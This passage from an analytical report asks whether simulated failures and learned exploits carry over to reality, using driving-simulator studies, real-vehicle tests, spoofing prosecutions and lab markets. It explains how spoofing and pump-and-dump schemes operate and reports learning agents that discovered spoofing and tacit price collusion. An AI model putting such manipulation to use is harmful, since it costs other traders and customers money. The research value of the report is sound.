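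The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these were scenarios in which the car drove safely. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. If that figure holds for each system, then of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only about 7% for Autoware Mini and 4% for FrenetiX failed in both. The overall agreement rate can therefore be high even when the simulators rarely agree on failures.

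A search in the less detailed simulator may waste time on false alarms, which are failures that don't occur in the more detailed one, and it will miss failures that occur only there. The main text of the paper describes missed failures as much more common, but figures in a footnote imply that false alarms are about twice as common for one system and three times as common for the other.

Based on the same figures, if failures in the two simulators were unrelated, one system would fail in both simulators in about 3.9% of scenarios and the other in about 1.2%. The actual rate was 1.7%, which is below chance for the first system and only slightly above it for the second. In these scenarios, failure in the less detailed simulator was a poor predictor of failure in the more detailed one. Agreement may have been lower because a search program chose some of the scenarios, and such searches tend to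 find failures specific to the simulator they run in.

SimFusion uses a classifier to predict whether the simulators will agree on a scenario. If the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, the scenario runs in the simpler simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues then checked the reported failures in the detailed simulator. SimFusion found an average of 156 confirmed failures per search, compared with 74 when searching only in the detailed simulator and 8 when searching only in the simpler one. It also used 31% fewer detailed runs than the search that used only the detailed simulator.

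The SimFusion paper attributes the improvement to the classifier, but its control experiment suggests that the classifier contributed only a small part. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose between the simulators at random was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. Based on those percentages, the random version would have found roughly twice as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone.

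SimFusion also missed failures. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simpler simulator in the more detailed one. For Autoware Mini in the emergency-braking scenario, 20% of them failed, and for FrenetiX, 16% failed. If an exploit makes no profit in a simple market simulator, that is similarly weak grounds for dismissing it.

### When simulators share an error

Two simulators can agree because they contain the same mistake. Shared code, such as a common game engine, is the most obvious source, but shared training data can have the same effect. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five neural networks with different designs. All five had learned from order-book records, and all five reacted to large orders in the same unrealistic way. A pump and dump that relied on this reaction could work in all five and still fail on a real exchange.

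Simulators written independently can also share an assumption. Zhou et al. and Tsaknaki et al. wrote separate simulations to answer different questions, but both set the price with a formula that gives large orders less impact per share than small ones. An exploit that profits from the shape of that formula could succeed in both.

The program being tested can also make simulators agree misleadingly. Before their main experiment, MultiSim's developers tried a version of the driving model TCP trained in CARLA, and it failed consistently in BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. After they retrained it on images from those three simulators, it completed all the simple test roads. The earlier failures counted as simulator-agnostic, but unfamiliar simulated images probably caused them, rather than the roads. A trading agent could similarly fail or succeed in several simulators because they all present prices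 in a form that no real exchange uses.

### When only one simulator is right

A real failure may appear in only one simulator because the others leave out something it depends on. For example, BeamNG models how a car's body bends, while Donkey and Udacity do not. Requiring a failure to appear in every simulator would discard any that depends on bending, and adding more simulators that don't model bending would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

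When an exploit fails in the second simulator, the investigator should check the written claim to see whether that simulator contains everything the exploit needs. If something is missing, adding it to the second simulator and removing it from the first will show whether it explains the different results. Suppose a pump and dump stops working in the first simulator when trend followers are removed and starts working in the second when they are added. Both simulators then show that the exploit depends on trend followers, and the investigator still has to find out whether real traders follow trends strongly enough for it to work.

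Sometimes the feature missing from the second simulator is an artifact of the first. In BeamNG, cars often moved into the left lane shortly before the end of the road, and the researchers suspected that the way the simulator draws the road's end caused this. Cars did not do this in Donkey or Udacity. Real roads don't usually end in an empty field, so a failure that depends on such an ending is of little interest.

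### What counts as an independent second market

A second market simulator is most informative if it differs from the first in how orders move the price, who else is trading, and who wrote the code.

| Part of the simulator | Too similar to the first | More independent |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact | The same formula with a different coefficient | An order book that traders refill, if the first simulator uses a formula |
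| Other traders | More traders following the same rule | Traders that another team designed for another purpose or fitted to different data |
| Code | A modified copy, or a new program built on the same exchange software | A program that another team wrote from scratch |

Changing the other traders is the hardest part. Mizuta's pump and dump needs traders who chase rising prices, so a market without them will not reproduce it. But copying Mizuta's traders into a new program repeats the assumption that real traders behave this way. A simulator whose traders learned their behavior from real order records is a better choice, because they will chase prices only if something in the data leads them to. The investigator would still have to check that they react realistically to large orders.

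The exploit also needs careful translation. Porting the pedestrian test from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC took Borg and colleagues considerable work during a two-month research visit. Even then, about 20% of the messages from Pro-SiVIC never reached the warning system, so they ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common result. For a market exploit, order sizes should stay the same relative to trading volume, and the delays between orders should allow for the same amount of other trading. Running a few ordinary strategies in both simulators first can reveal translation errors. MultiSim's developers similarly ran their driving programs ten times on each of 16 simple roads in every simulator.

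The spoofing experiments by Cartea and colleagues and by Byrd come close to an independent replication, although neither was intended as one. Cartea and colleagues used a compact mathematical model and Byrd used a full simulated exchange, but the agents in both learned behavior that the researchers classed as spoofing. This makes it unlikely that a programming error in one simulator explains the result. However, the researchers built both markets to include traders who react to the balance of waiting orders. The experiments therefore show that a learner can exploit such traders in two quite different markets, but they don't measure how strongly real traders react.

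## Trying simulated failures on real machines

A failure can appear in several simulators and still not occur in the real system. The direct check is to carry out the same actions on the real system. Almost nobody can do this with a market exploit, but engineers can do it with cars, drones and robots, using closed tracks and dummies in place of people.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe how a simulator can raise false alarms by producing failures that don't occur in reality, or create false confidence by missing failures that do. They reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported how often tests passed or how often the automated driver disengaged.

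### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried simulated failures on a real car. They built a digital copy of a test track in California from laser scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. Three numbers define each test: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A test counts as unsafe if the car's center, which is 2.1 meters behind the front bumper, comes within 2.5 meters of the pedestrian.

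A program drew 1,294 combinations of these numbers at random and simulated each one. About 2% were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose two unsafe tests (F), three marginal ones that were safe but close to unsafe combinations (M), and two that were safe and surrounded by other safe combinations (S). On the real track, a motor pulled a dummy across the road. A person started the motor by hand when a timer ran out. Eight people needed half a day to set this up, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

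| Test | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

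Five of the eight track runs of tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of the other tests, 14 (93.3%) were safe.

If the eight runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe runs would be roughly 31% to 86%. But they are repeats of only two tests, so they are weak evidence about other simulated failures. Both tests produced an unsafe run at least once, but two out of two rules out only true rates below 22%. The comparison with the safe tests is more informative, because if the simulated results were unrelated to what the real car did, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time, again assuming independent runs.

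The tests also came from random sampling, not from an optimizer that kept pushing the car closer to the pedestrian. Random sampling selects less for simulator errors than an optimizer does, so a learned exploit might recur less often on a real machine.

Among the supposedly safe tests, only the first run of M3 was unsafe. In simulation, the car stayed at least 5.85 meters from the pedestrian, the second-largest distance of the seven tests, but in that run on the track it came within 1.94 meters. The distances in the other two runs were close to the simulated one, so a team that ran the test only once could have concluded that it was safe or that it was unsafe.

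Starting the dummy by hand may explain some of this variation. To measure the gap without such errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five more times each, using the timings actually achieved on the track. The largest deviation in position or timing was 5 to 11 meters or seconds between the car's simulated and real paths, but only 1 to 4 between simulated paths. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator misrepresented a slight uphill slope.

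A failure that recurs on a real machine may have a different cause than it had in simulation. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs to diagnose them. In the collision, the car's software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding and going ahead. They diagnosed only the track runs, so the simulated car may have failed for other reasons.

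### Simulated failures on a drone, a car and a rover

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested the software of a search-and-rescue drone in 11,160 simulated flights, in which commands from a human pilot or a safety system arrived at awkward moments. The flights revealed 11 apparent problems, but three were mistakes in the rules that defined a failure. The researchers tested six of the remaining eight in real flights, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched rapidly between two flight modes and nearly crashed before the pilot took over.

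The two failures that did not recur both involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a warning, a return or a landing when the drone crosses it. The researchers concluded that the simulator models geofences poorly, so they have reason to distrust any other simulated failure that involves one.

The researchers did not test the last two problems in flight. One required GPS interference that they could not control, and the other risked a crash. Skipping such tests can distort the measured share of simulated failures that recur on real machines, because the most dangerous failures are the least likely to be tested. Still, the development team had found only one of the problems on its own in 18 months, despite hundreds of real flights. The simulator had errors, but it also revealed real weaknesses that ordinary use had missed.

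*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recreated two computer-generated scenarios with a real vehicle on a closed road, 15 times each. The vehicle reacted too late in 73.3% of runs with a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden spot, and it failed to avoid a collision in 60% of runs with an accelerating scooter. The paper calls this definitive evidence that its scenarios are not just simulation artifacts. The vehicle clearly struggled in both situations, but the experiment included no real runs of scenarios that were safe in simulation, so it can't show whether the simulator distinguishes dangerous situations from harmless ones.

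Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) did include such runs in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*. They studied a small rover that follows a track using a camera and a neural network. They used an evolutionary search to look for patches of noise that would make the network steer wrongly when added to the camera image. From 600 results, they selected 30 that had driven the simulated rover off the track and 30 that had not. They simulated each one twice and tried it once on the real rover. The table counts the two simulated runs separately.

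| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 simulated failures, 58 (95%) recurred on the real rover, but the rover failed with most of the patches. Each real run counts twice in the table, so the 86 real failures represent 43 of the 60 patches, or 72%. If the simulator's results had been random, about 72% of its failures would still have recurred. The real track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which made it easier to leave. It is fairer to compare the real rover's failure rate after simulated failures (95%) with its rate after simulated passes (47%). The difference shows that the simulator was informative, but a simulated pass was almost no assurance of safety.

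### Errors in both directions

The same simulator can raise false alarms about one program and miss the failures of another. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested two driving programs on a small-scale car that had to follow a lane and avoid obstacles. One was a neural network that steers from camera images, and the other detects obstacles with a laser sensor and plans a path around them.

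The researchers also used two setups that combine simulation and reality. In the first, a real car moves around a room, but its program receives simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the car uses its real sensors, and software adds simulated objects to what they record. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the road.

| Program and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
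|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Laser, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the difficult course, the simulator raised false alarms about the camera program and missed every failure of the laser program. In the unfamiliar room, it missed every failure of the camera program too. The results were much closer to reality when the car used its real sensors, which suggests that the simulated sensor data caused most of the errors.

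The researchers tested this explanation by giving the laser program the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so its failures had come from obstacle detection, which the simulator had made too easy.

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale car with its digital copy over 642 laps. Three neural networks steered the car while the researchers degraded its camera images with noise, blur, fog and other effects. Overall failure rates were almost identical, at 69% in simulation and 72% on the physical car. However, the severity of the result was the same in only 165 of 285 cases. The physical car did worse in 76 cases and better in 44.

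Of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical car. The networks' uncertainty about their steering in simulation helped to identify these cases. The 42 tests with above-median uncertainty included 21 of the 25 failures, so repeating only those tests on the car would have caught most of them.

Stocco and colleagues also used an algorithm to calculate a pattern that would push the steering in one direction when added to the images. This resembles a learned exploit more closely than blur or fog does, and the simulator exaggerated the danger. The car failed in 32 of 36 simulated tests but only 22 of 36 physical ones. One network, Chauffeur, failed in 8 of 12 simulated tests and never on the physical car. They suggest that the pattern is less effective on real images because those images are noisier and less predictable. Sohail and colleagues' patches, which also came from an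 optimizer, carried over from simulation much better, but the two experiments are too different to show which result is typical.

Stocco and colleagues trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the program in the physical car was not exactly the one in the simulator. Some of the differences between the two cars may therefore come from the training and not from errors in the simulator.

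### Which simulated results companies trust

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees judged a simulator by its purpose, and thought that one good enough for testing how a car plans its path could still be unsuitable for testing how it perceives its surroundings. They relied on physical tests for hardware faults, communication delays and sensor effects. One reported that a driving program can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a vehicle's computer, a change that a simulation of the original program would not reveal.

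Another interviewee warned that dangerous scenarios produced by optimizers or AI can be unrealistic. Companies add recordings from real roads to their collections of scenarios, but no interviewee described an established method for deciding whether a scenario is realistic enough. Seven of the nine interviewees were existing contacts of the researchers, so their views may not be typical of the industry.

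*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) asked robot engineers about failures that a search program had found in simulation. The engineers considered the failures realistic but still recommended checking them on real robots.

### Why good average transfer is not enough

Robot builders often vary a simulator's parameters at random during training, as Muratore and colleagues did. An investigator can rerun a finished exploit with parameters varied in the same way and count how often it still works. But the real parameters may lie outside the chosen range, and every version of the simulator shares the faults that these parameters don't affect. For example, varying the wind and the GPS signal would not have corrected the drone simulator's geofence.

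Another common check is whether strategies or tests rank in the same order in simulation as in reality. Rank correlation measures this on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. For Fremont and colleagues' seven tests, the rank correlation between the simulated distance and the average distance on the track is 0.57, which could easily be chance with so few tests.

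Sohail and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.617 between the simulated and real times to failure for the 27 patches that caused failures in both. If the times follow a bell curve, the simulator would correctly predict which of two randomly chosen failures happens sooner in reality about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A simulator's rankings can agree closely with the real ones and still be completely wrong about the one strategy that matters. Suppose a simulator ranks 100 strategies, and the one it ranks best is actually the worst. If it puts the other 99 in the right order, the rank correlation is still 0.94. A learned exploit is the strategy that an optimizer ranked best, so the simulator's general record is less reassuring about it than about any other strategy.

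The same problem affects tests of a policy's average performance. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), four standard stress tests failed to make a simulated walking robot fall in 1,000 trials. An adversary trained to push the robot at the worst moments made it fall every time. A policy can perform well under many ordinary conditions and still fail under one that an optimizer has chosen. To learn whether that condition is dangerous outside the simulator, the investigator has to try it, or something very close to it, on the real robot.

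### What carries over to markets

A test of an exploit in a real market can follow the design of these experiments. Like a test in a second simulator, it needs repeated runs and harmless strategies for comparison, and it should check whether the profit has the same cause as in the original simulator. But the share of simulated failures that recurred on a car or a rover doesn't show how many market exploits are real, because those machines failed because of cameras, motors and software, while a pump and dump depends on how other traders react.

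Physics also doesn't change in response to an exploit, so a car with unchanged software will have the same weakness next year. In a market, traders who lose money to a manipulator may stop chasing rising prices, and an exchange or regulator may block the manipulator's account. An exploit that works today might then fail next month. One that fails in a real test may be a simulator artifact, or it may have worked until other traders learned to avoid it. Adaptation doesn't always remove the weakness, since the manipulator can also change tactics.

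Some parts of a market behave more like a machine. An exchange's rules for matching orders stay the same until the exchange changes them, however much money someone makes from them. If an exploit depends only on those rules, the exchange can try it on a copy of its own software.

A car can be tested on a closed track, but an exploit that depends on other traders can't be tried on a real market without risking harm to them. Trying it with a smaller order doesn't solve the problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that results from a small-scale car don't necessarily apply to a full-size one, and a small order is an even poorer substitute for a large one. Under the square-root law, a metaorder one-hundredth of the size has one-tenth of the price impact, which may be too small to distinguish from ordinary price changes or to make other traders follow. For most exploits of this kind, the evidence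 has to come from trades that other people have already made.

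## Looking for the strategy in real markets

Testing a learned exploit on a real market would be illegal, but court files and exchange records contain orders from traders who have manipulated markets. Economists have also paid volunteers to trade in small laboratory markets that included a manipulator. For pricing algorithms, researchers found a harm in simulation and then looked for it in a real industry.

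### Prosecuted spoofing

*Machines in markets* (Do, 2023) includes a study, conducted with Tālis Putniņš, of spoofing prosecutions around the world from 2010 to 2020. Do and Putniņš collected details from court and regulatory documents, and filed freedom-of-information requests when the documents contained too little. For many cases, they could reconstruct individual orders and trades.

In a typical case, the spoofer places a fairly small genuine order at or near the best price on one side of the market, then one or more large orders on the other side. Once the genuine order fills, the spoofer cancels the large ones and often repeats the process in the opposite direction. The spoofers ranged from a day trader working in a bedroom to some of the biggest institutions on Wall Street. Some placed orders by hand and others used algorithms.

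One cycle usually earns little. A spoofer who buys 500 shares at $10.00 and sells them at $10.20 makes $100 before fees, so spoofing is lucrative only if it can be repeated hundreds or thousands of times a day. Do and Putniņš argue that automation has also helped spoofers because programs that execute large orders often look at the waiting orders on both sides of the book before deciding whether to wait or trade immediately, and a spoofer can exploit this predictable reaction. Byrd, and Cartea and colleagues, each built a similar reaction into their simulated markets, so the prosecuted cases support one of the main assumptions behind the spoofing their agents learned.

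The cases are weaker evidence about profit. Because the legal definition depends on intent, a regulator doesn't have to show that the orders moved the price or made money. We can't infer the profit from the size of the penalty either. In January 2020, the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, ordered the Korean firm Mirae to pay $700,000 because a trader at Daewoo Securities, which Mirae later acquired, had spoofed S&P 500 futures between December 2014 and April 2016. The trader might have earned much more than the penalty, or very little.

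The number of cases is also small. Milbank's *Spoofing under US and UK law*, a law firm's guide, counts 61 CFTC spoofing actions since Congress banned the practice in 2010, and 15 criminal cases against 20 people for spoofing in derivatives. These cases include only people who were caught. Suppose 1,000 traders try spoofing and 100 of them make money. If regulators catch 20% of the profitable spoofers, because they trade more and attract more complaints, but only 1% of the others, they will prosecute 20 profitable spoofers and 9 unprofitable ones. In the court record, 69% of spoofers would be profitable, compared with 10% of all spoofers. The bias could also run the other way, if the most successful spoofers are the best at hiding.

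A detector trained on prosecuted cases has the same problem. Do and Putniņš developed several measures that separate spoofing from legitimate trading, such as an unusually high rate of cancellations and a lopsided order book that keeps switching sides. An investigator can calculate these measures for a learned exploit's orders. A match means there are real cases to compare it with, but a poor match may only mean the strategy is new. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) considers the regulatory cases too few to learn from, so it looks for spoofing without labeled examples. It assumes that a real spoofer has to act fast and therefore uses a simple strategy, but a strategy that a neural network learned in advance may not be simple.

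### Complete order records

Researchers don't have to rely on prosecutions if an exchange gives them every order with a code for the account that placed it. In *Microstructure-based manipulation*, Lee, Eom and Park (2013) used such records from the Korea Exchange to look for orders that had little chance of trading but made the order book look lopsided under the exchange's disclosure rule at the time. About half of these orders accompanied day trading. The spoofers preferred volatile, low-priced stocks of small companies with less transparent management, and they earned substantial extra profits.

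Those profits are some of the best evidence that spoofing can pay in a real market. But they don't show how much of the money came from spoofing, because people who spoof may also be quicker or more skilled than other traders.

The exchange later changed its disclosure rule, and the frequency of spoofing orders fell drastically. This resembles a removal test on a real market. Spoofers apparently relied on the old rule, so a simulator that shows traders different information from the real exchange could easily be wrong about whether spoofing works. But Lee and colleagues measured only one kind of order, and spoofers may have switched to another.

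Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, searched the records of 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011. They based their definition on US court cases. A buy order counts as a spoof if it meets six conditions, and the rules for sell orders mirror them:

- The trader eventually cancels it.
- Its price is higher than the best existing buy order.
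- The trader places it within one second after a genuine sell order.
- It is larger than the genuine order.
- The trader cancels it within one second after the genuine order trades or is itself canceled.
- The trader buys nothing during the second in which the spoof appears.

The average stock had 128 attempted spoofing orders a day, of which 5 succeeded. That would be about 635 successes on a day when all 127 stocks were in the sample. The 61 CFTC actions therefore probably reflect only a small part of the spoofing that occurs, even though one action can cover thousands of orders.

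"Success" here means that the genuine order traded. Some of those orders would have traded without the spoof, and the count doesn't measure profit. Brogaard and colleagues can't observe intent, so some of the orders they flagged may be legitimate. They chose strict conditions to exclude market makers, and expect to have undercounted spoofing as a result.

Their conditions would also miss some learned exploits. The market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model places the large, misleading order first and the order it wants to fill afterward, which does not meet the third condition. The Korean orders would probably not meet the second, because a buy order above the best existing price has a good chance of trading. An investigator searching real records for a learned exploit should therefore base the search rule on the exploit's own orders rather than on a standard definition of spoofing. Even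 then, finding no match shows only that nobody in the sample tried the exploit.

Brogaard and colleagues also estimated the harm to other traders. They compared days with more and less successful spoofing, but spoofers may choose days when trading is already expensive or volatile. To account for this, they used 12 announcements of manipulation cases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. US law covers Canadian stocks that also trade in the United States, and spoofing in those stocks fell by 0.19 standard deviations in the five days after an announcement, relative to stocks that trade only in Canada. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in successful spoofing.

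| Measure | Simple comparison | Using SEC announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of one-minute returns | +3.5% | +12.3% |
| Effective spread, the trading cost that investors actually pay | +27.8% | +65% |
| Size of pricing errors | +8.7% | +26% |

The estimates in the second column rest on the assumption that the announcements affected costs and volatility only by reducing spoofing. But the announcements were about manipulation in general. One concerned four people charged with inflating the share prices of two tiny companies. If the announcements also discouraged other kinds of manipulation, the method overstates the effect of the drop in spoofing by attributing all of the improvement to it.

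Neither column shows how far a particular spoof moves the price, which an investigator needs to know for a simulator. The investigator can still use the Canadian data to test predictions about where an exploit should appear. Spoofing was more common in stocks that had a wide effective spread the day before. This fits the lower spoofing profits that Gu, Wang and colleagues found in simulated markets with an active market maker. Brogaard and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wang that used account data from Taiwan's futures market and found spoofing profitable there.

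### Manipulators in laboratory markets

A laboratory market can test an untried strategy with people whose reactions nobody programmed. In *Price manipulation in an experimental asset market* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2009), 12 people traded an asset worth either a high or a low amount, and only three of them knew which. Some of the markets also included a computer program that had no information about the value. It bought a fixed number of shares early on and sold them later.

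When the value was low, the last price was significantly higher in the markets with the program. Some of the uninformed traders took its early offers as a sign that somebody knew the value was high, and pushed the price up further. When the value was high, the price was close to the truth with or without the program. The program lost money on average, although it sometimes made a profit. A price effect alone therefore does not confirm an exploit, because the manipulator can move the price and still pay too much for the shares.

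A follow-up, *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2008), produced nearly the opposite result. It was released as a working paper before the first study appeared in a journal. The experiment had 432 students in 36 sessions of 12, trading an asset worth 125, 375 or 525 units of experimental money in five-minute rounds. In some sessions, four students knew the exact value. In others, either six or all twelve received a partial clue, such as that the value was not 375. Half of the sessions included a program that bought 10 shares, bidding up to 20 units more than the highest existing offer, and then sold those and the 4 it started with.

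This program never changed the average last price. It raised the average price during the round only when four students knew the exact value and that value was 125. When the clues were partial, its purchases had no significant effect, perhaps because the other students had less reason to think that an eager buyer knew the value. Even so, the program always earned more than the typical uninformed student, and when everyone had a partial clue, it earned significantly more than the average trader.

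Some of that income may not come from manipulation. Anyone who sells 4 shares for more than they are worth makes money, and the program sold its initial shares in every round regardless of their value. A useful control would be a program that sells its 4 shares at the same times but never buys.

These experiments support one step of a pump and dump like the one Mizuta's algorithm found, since people do sometimes raise their own offers after watching someone else buy. But Mizuta's simulated traders do so because they extrapolate a trend, whereas the volunteers seem to have suspected inside knowledge. If suspicion is the cause, the scheme should work best when other traders believe somebody is well informed, and a simulator whose traders follow every trend would predict success in too many markets.

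Several features of the laboratory made manipulation easier than it might be elsewhere. The program bought 10 shares, about a fifth of the 48 that the students held. The students also couldn't sell shares they didn't own, so those who knew the price was too high could do little to lower it after selling their own. On the other hand, the instructions told them that an uninformed robot was trading, a warning that a real manipulator would not give. The students had only a few rounds to learn from their mistakes and earned about €16 for 90 minutes, so professionals with more at stake might react differently.

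Traders can also defend a market without help from its rules. Veiga and Vorsatz describe an experiment by Hanson and colleagues (2006) in which some traders received a bonus that depended on the median price. These traders bid more, but the price remained as accurate as before because the other traders offset their bids. A simulator whose traders never suspect manipulation would not reproduce this response.

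### The same experiment without people

Fonseca i Casas and Montero Montero (2026), in *Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation*, repeated the first of these experiments with virtual traders. These traders differ in experience, anxiety, independence and how analytically they think, and these traits determine how quickly they act and how much risk they take. Because the study used no human subjects, it can't add to the evidence that manipulation works on people, but it does provide a rare chance to compare simulated and human reactions to the same manipulator.

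| True value | Manipulating program | Average price, people | Average price, virtual traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 132 | 151 |
| 100 | Yes | 183 | 160 |
| 220 | No | 218 | 151 |
| 220 | Yes | 217 | 181 |

With human traders, the program raised the price by 51 when the asset's value was low and had almost no effect when it was high. With virtual traders, it raised the price by only 9 when the value was low and by 30 when it was high. Without the program, the human price was far higher when the asset was worth more, but the virtual price was 151 in both cases, so it did not reflect what the informed virtual traders knew. This may explain why the program's effects differed between the two markets.

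Fonseca i Casas and Montero Montero conclude that their results are coherent with the human experiment. Both do show the program raising prices, but the simulation has the larger effect in the wrong place. This important mismatch remains even though they had already adjusted the model after comparing an early version with the human results. In that version, the virtual traders relied too heavily on hunches about the value. Because of this adjustment, the final comparison is not an independent test.

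The simulation has no randomness, and small changes to the traders' traits lead to completely different results. The manipulating program made no profit in any of its 16 rounds, while the real one sometimes did. An optimizer that searched this market for a profitable manipulation would learn about 12 particular virtual traders.

An investigator could use the same design more strictly by submitting the exploit's orders to a laboratory market and a simulated copy of it, and deciding beforehand how closely the two reactions must match. Unlike the records of real metaorders, this test would measure how people react to the exploit itself, though only on a small scale.

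### High prices learned by algorithms

Pricing algorithms offer the clearest example of researchers finding a harm in simulation and then looking for it outside. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing firms that each set their price with Q-learning, the method Byrd's spoofing agent used. The programs could see the previous round's prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. To measure the result, the researchers calculated

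Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit the programs earned, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition, and π_M is the profit if the firms acted as a single monopolist. Δ is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, which also requires that firms avoid undercutting each other because they expect retaliation. To test for this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program then cut its price too, and both gradually returned to their former prices. A firm that undercut its rival would have lost more in the price war than it gained from the cut.

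Critics accept that the simulated prices were high but dispute the cause and whether it matters. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. One difficulty is that the programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. A firm could train its program in a simulator instead, but the program would then face rivals it had not trained with. In a 2026 study, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained programs with new partners, and most of the collusion disappeared.

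Another objection is that the programs never explored enough to discover that a lower price would earn more. Suppose two shops can each charge a high or a low price. They earn 10 each if both prices are high and 6 each if both are low, but a shop that undercuts its rival earns 13 and leaves the rival with 2. If a program happens to try the low price mostly when its rival's price is also low, and the high price mostly when its rival's is high, it records a profit of about 6 for the low price and about 10 for the high one. It then keeps the high price and rarely tries the low one again, so it doesn't learn that undercutting would earn 13, and both prices stay high without any threat of retaliation.

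*Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) found evidence for this explanation in simulated electricity markets where programs controlled energy storage. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what every other price would have earned. When the programs maximized only immediate profit, so the threat of later retaliation could not influence them, the first type could still end up close to the monopoly price, while the second type priced competitively. In the example above, a program of the second type would calculate that the low price would have earned 13 against a high-priced rival, and would switch to it.

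Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). They agree that too little exploration can produce high prices even where real collusion is impossible, which they call spurious collusion. But they argue that programs can also learn genuine collusion, depending on how much and how they explore. The forced price cut helps to tell the two apart, because a program that has merely failed to notice a better price has no reason to punish a rival for a price cut. The dispute was still unsettled in 2026, when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that collusion weakened if programs had more prices to choose from, perhaps partly because the programs had too little training.

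Spurious collusion is not necessarily a simulator artifact, because the mistake is in the learning program rather than the simulated market. The program would make the same mistake if a firm used it to set real prices, and customers would pay too much whether or not the programs would retaliate against price cuts. However, the high price would be fragile, because a firm that tried a lower price for a while, or bought better software, would discover that charging less earned more profit.

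### German gas stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for such an effect at German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software or when, so the paper tested each station's price history for structural breaks (sudden, lasting changes in behavior) in several markers of algorithmic pricing. Most of the breaks occurred around when the software became widely available.

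A station might adopt the software because its local market is changing, and that change could also affect its profit margin. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, meaning they relied only on the part of a station's adoption that headquarters' adoption predicts. Headquarters' decision is less likely to depend on conditions around one station.

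In the working-paper version, Assad and the same co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with competitors, but not at stations without any. In areas with exactly two stations, the average margin did not change when one station adopted the software, but it rose by 28% when both did. If a station earned 8 cents a liter, that would be an increase of a little over 2 cents.

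This pattern helps to rule out a harmless explanation. The table compares the results with what two explanations would lead one to expect.

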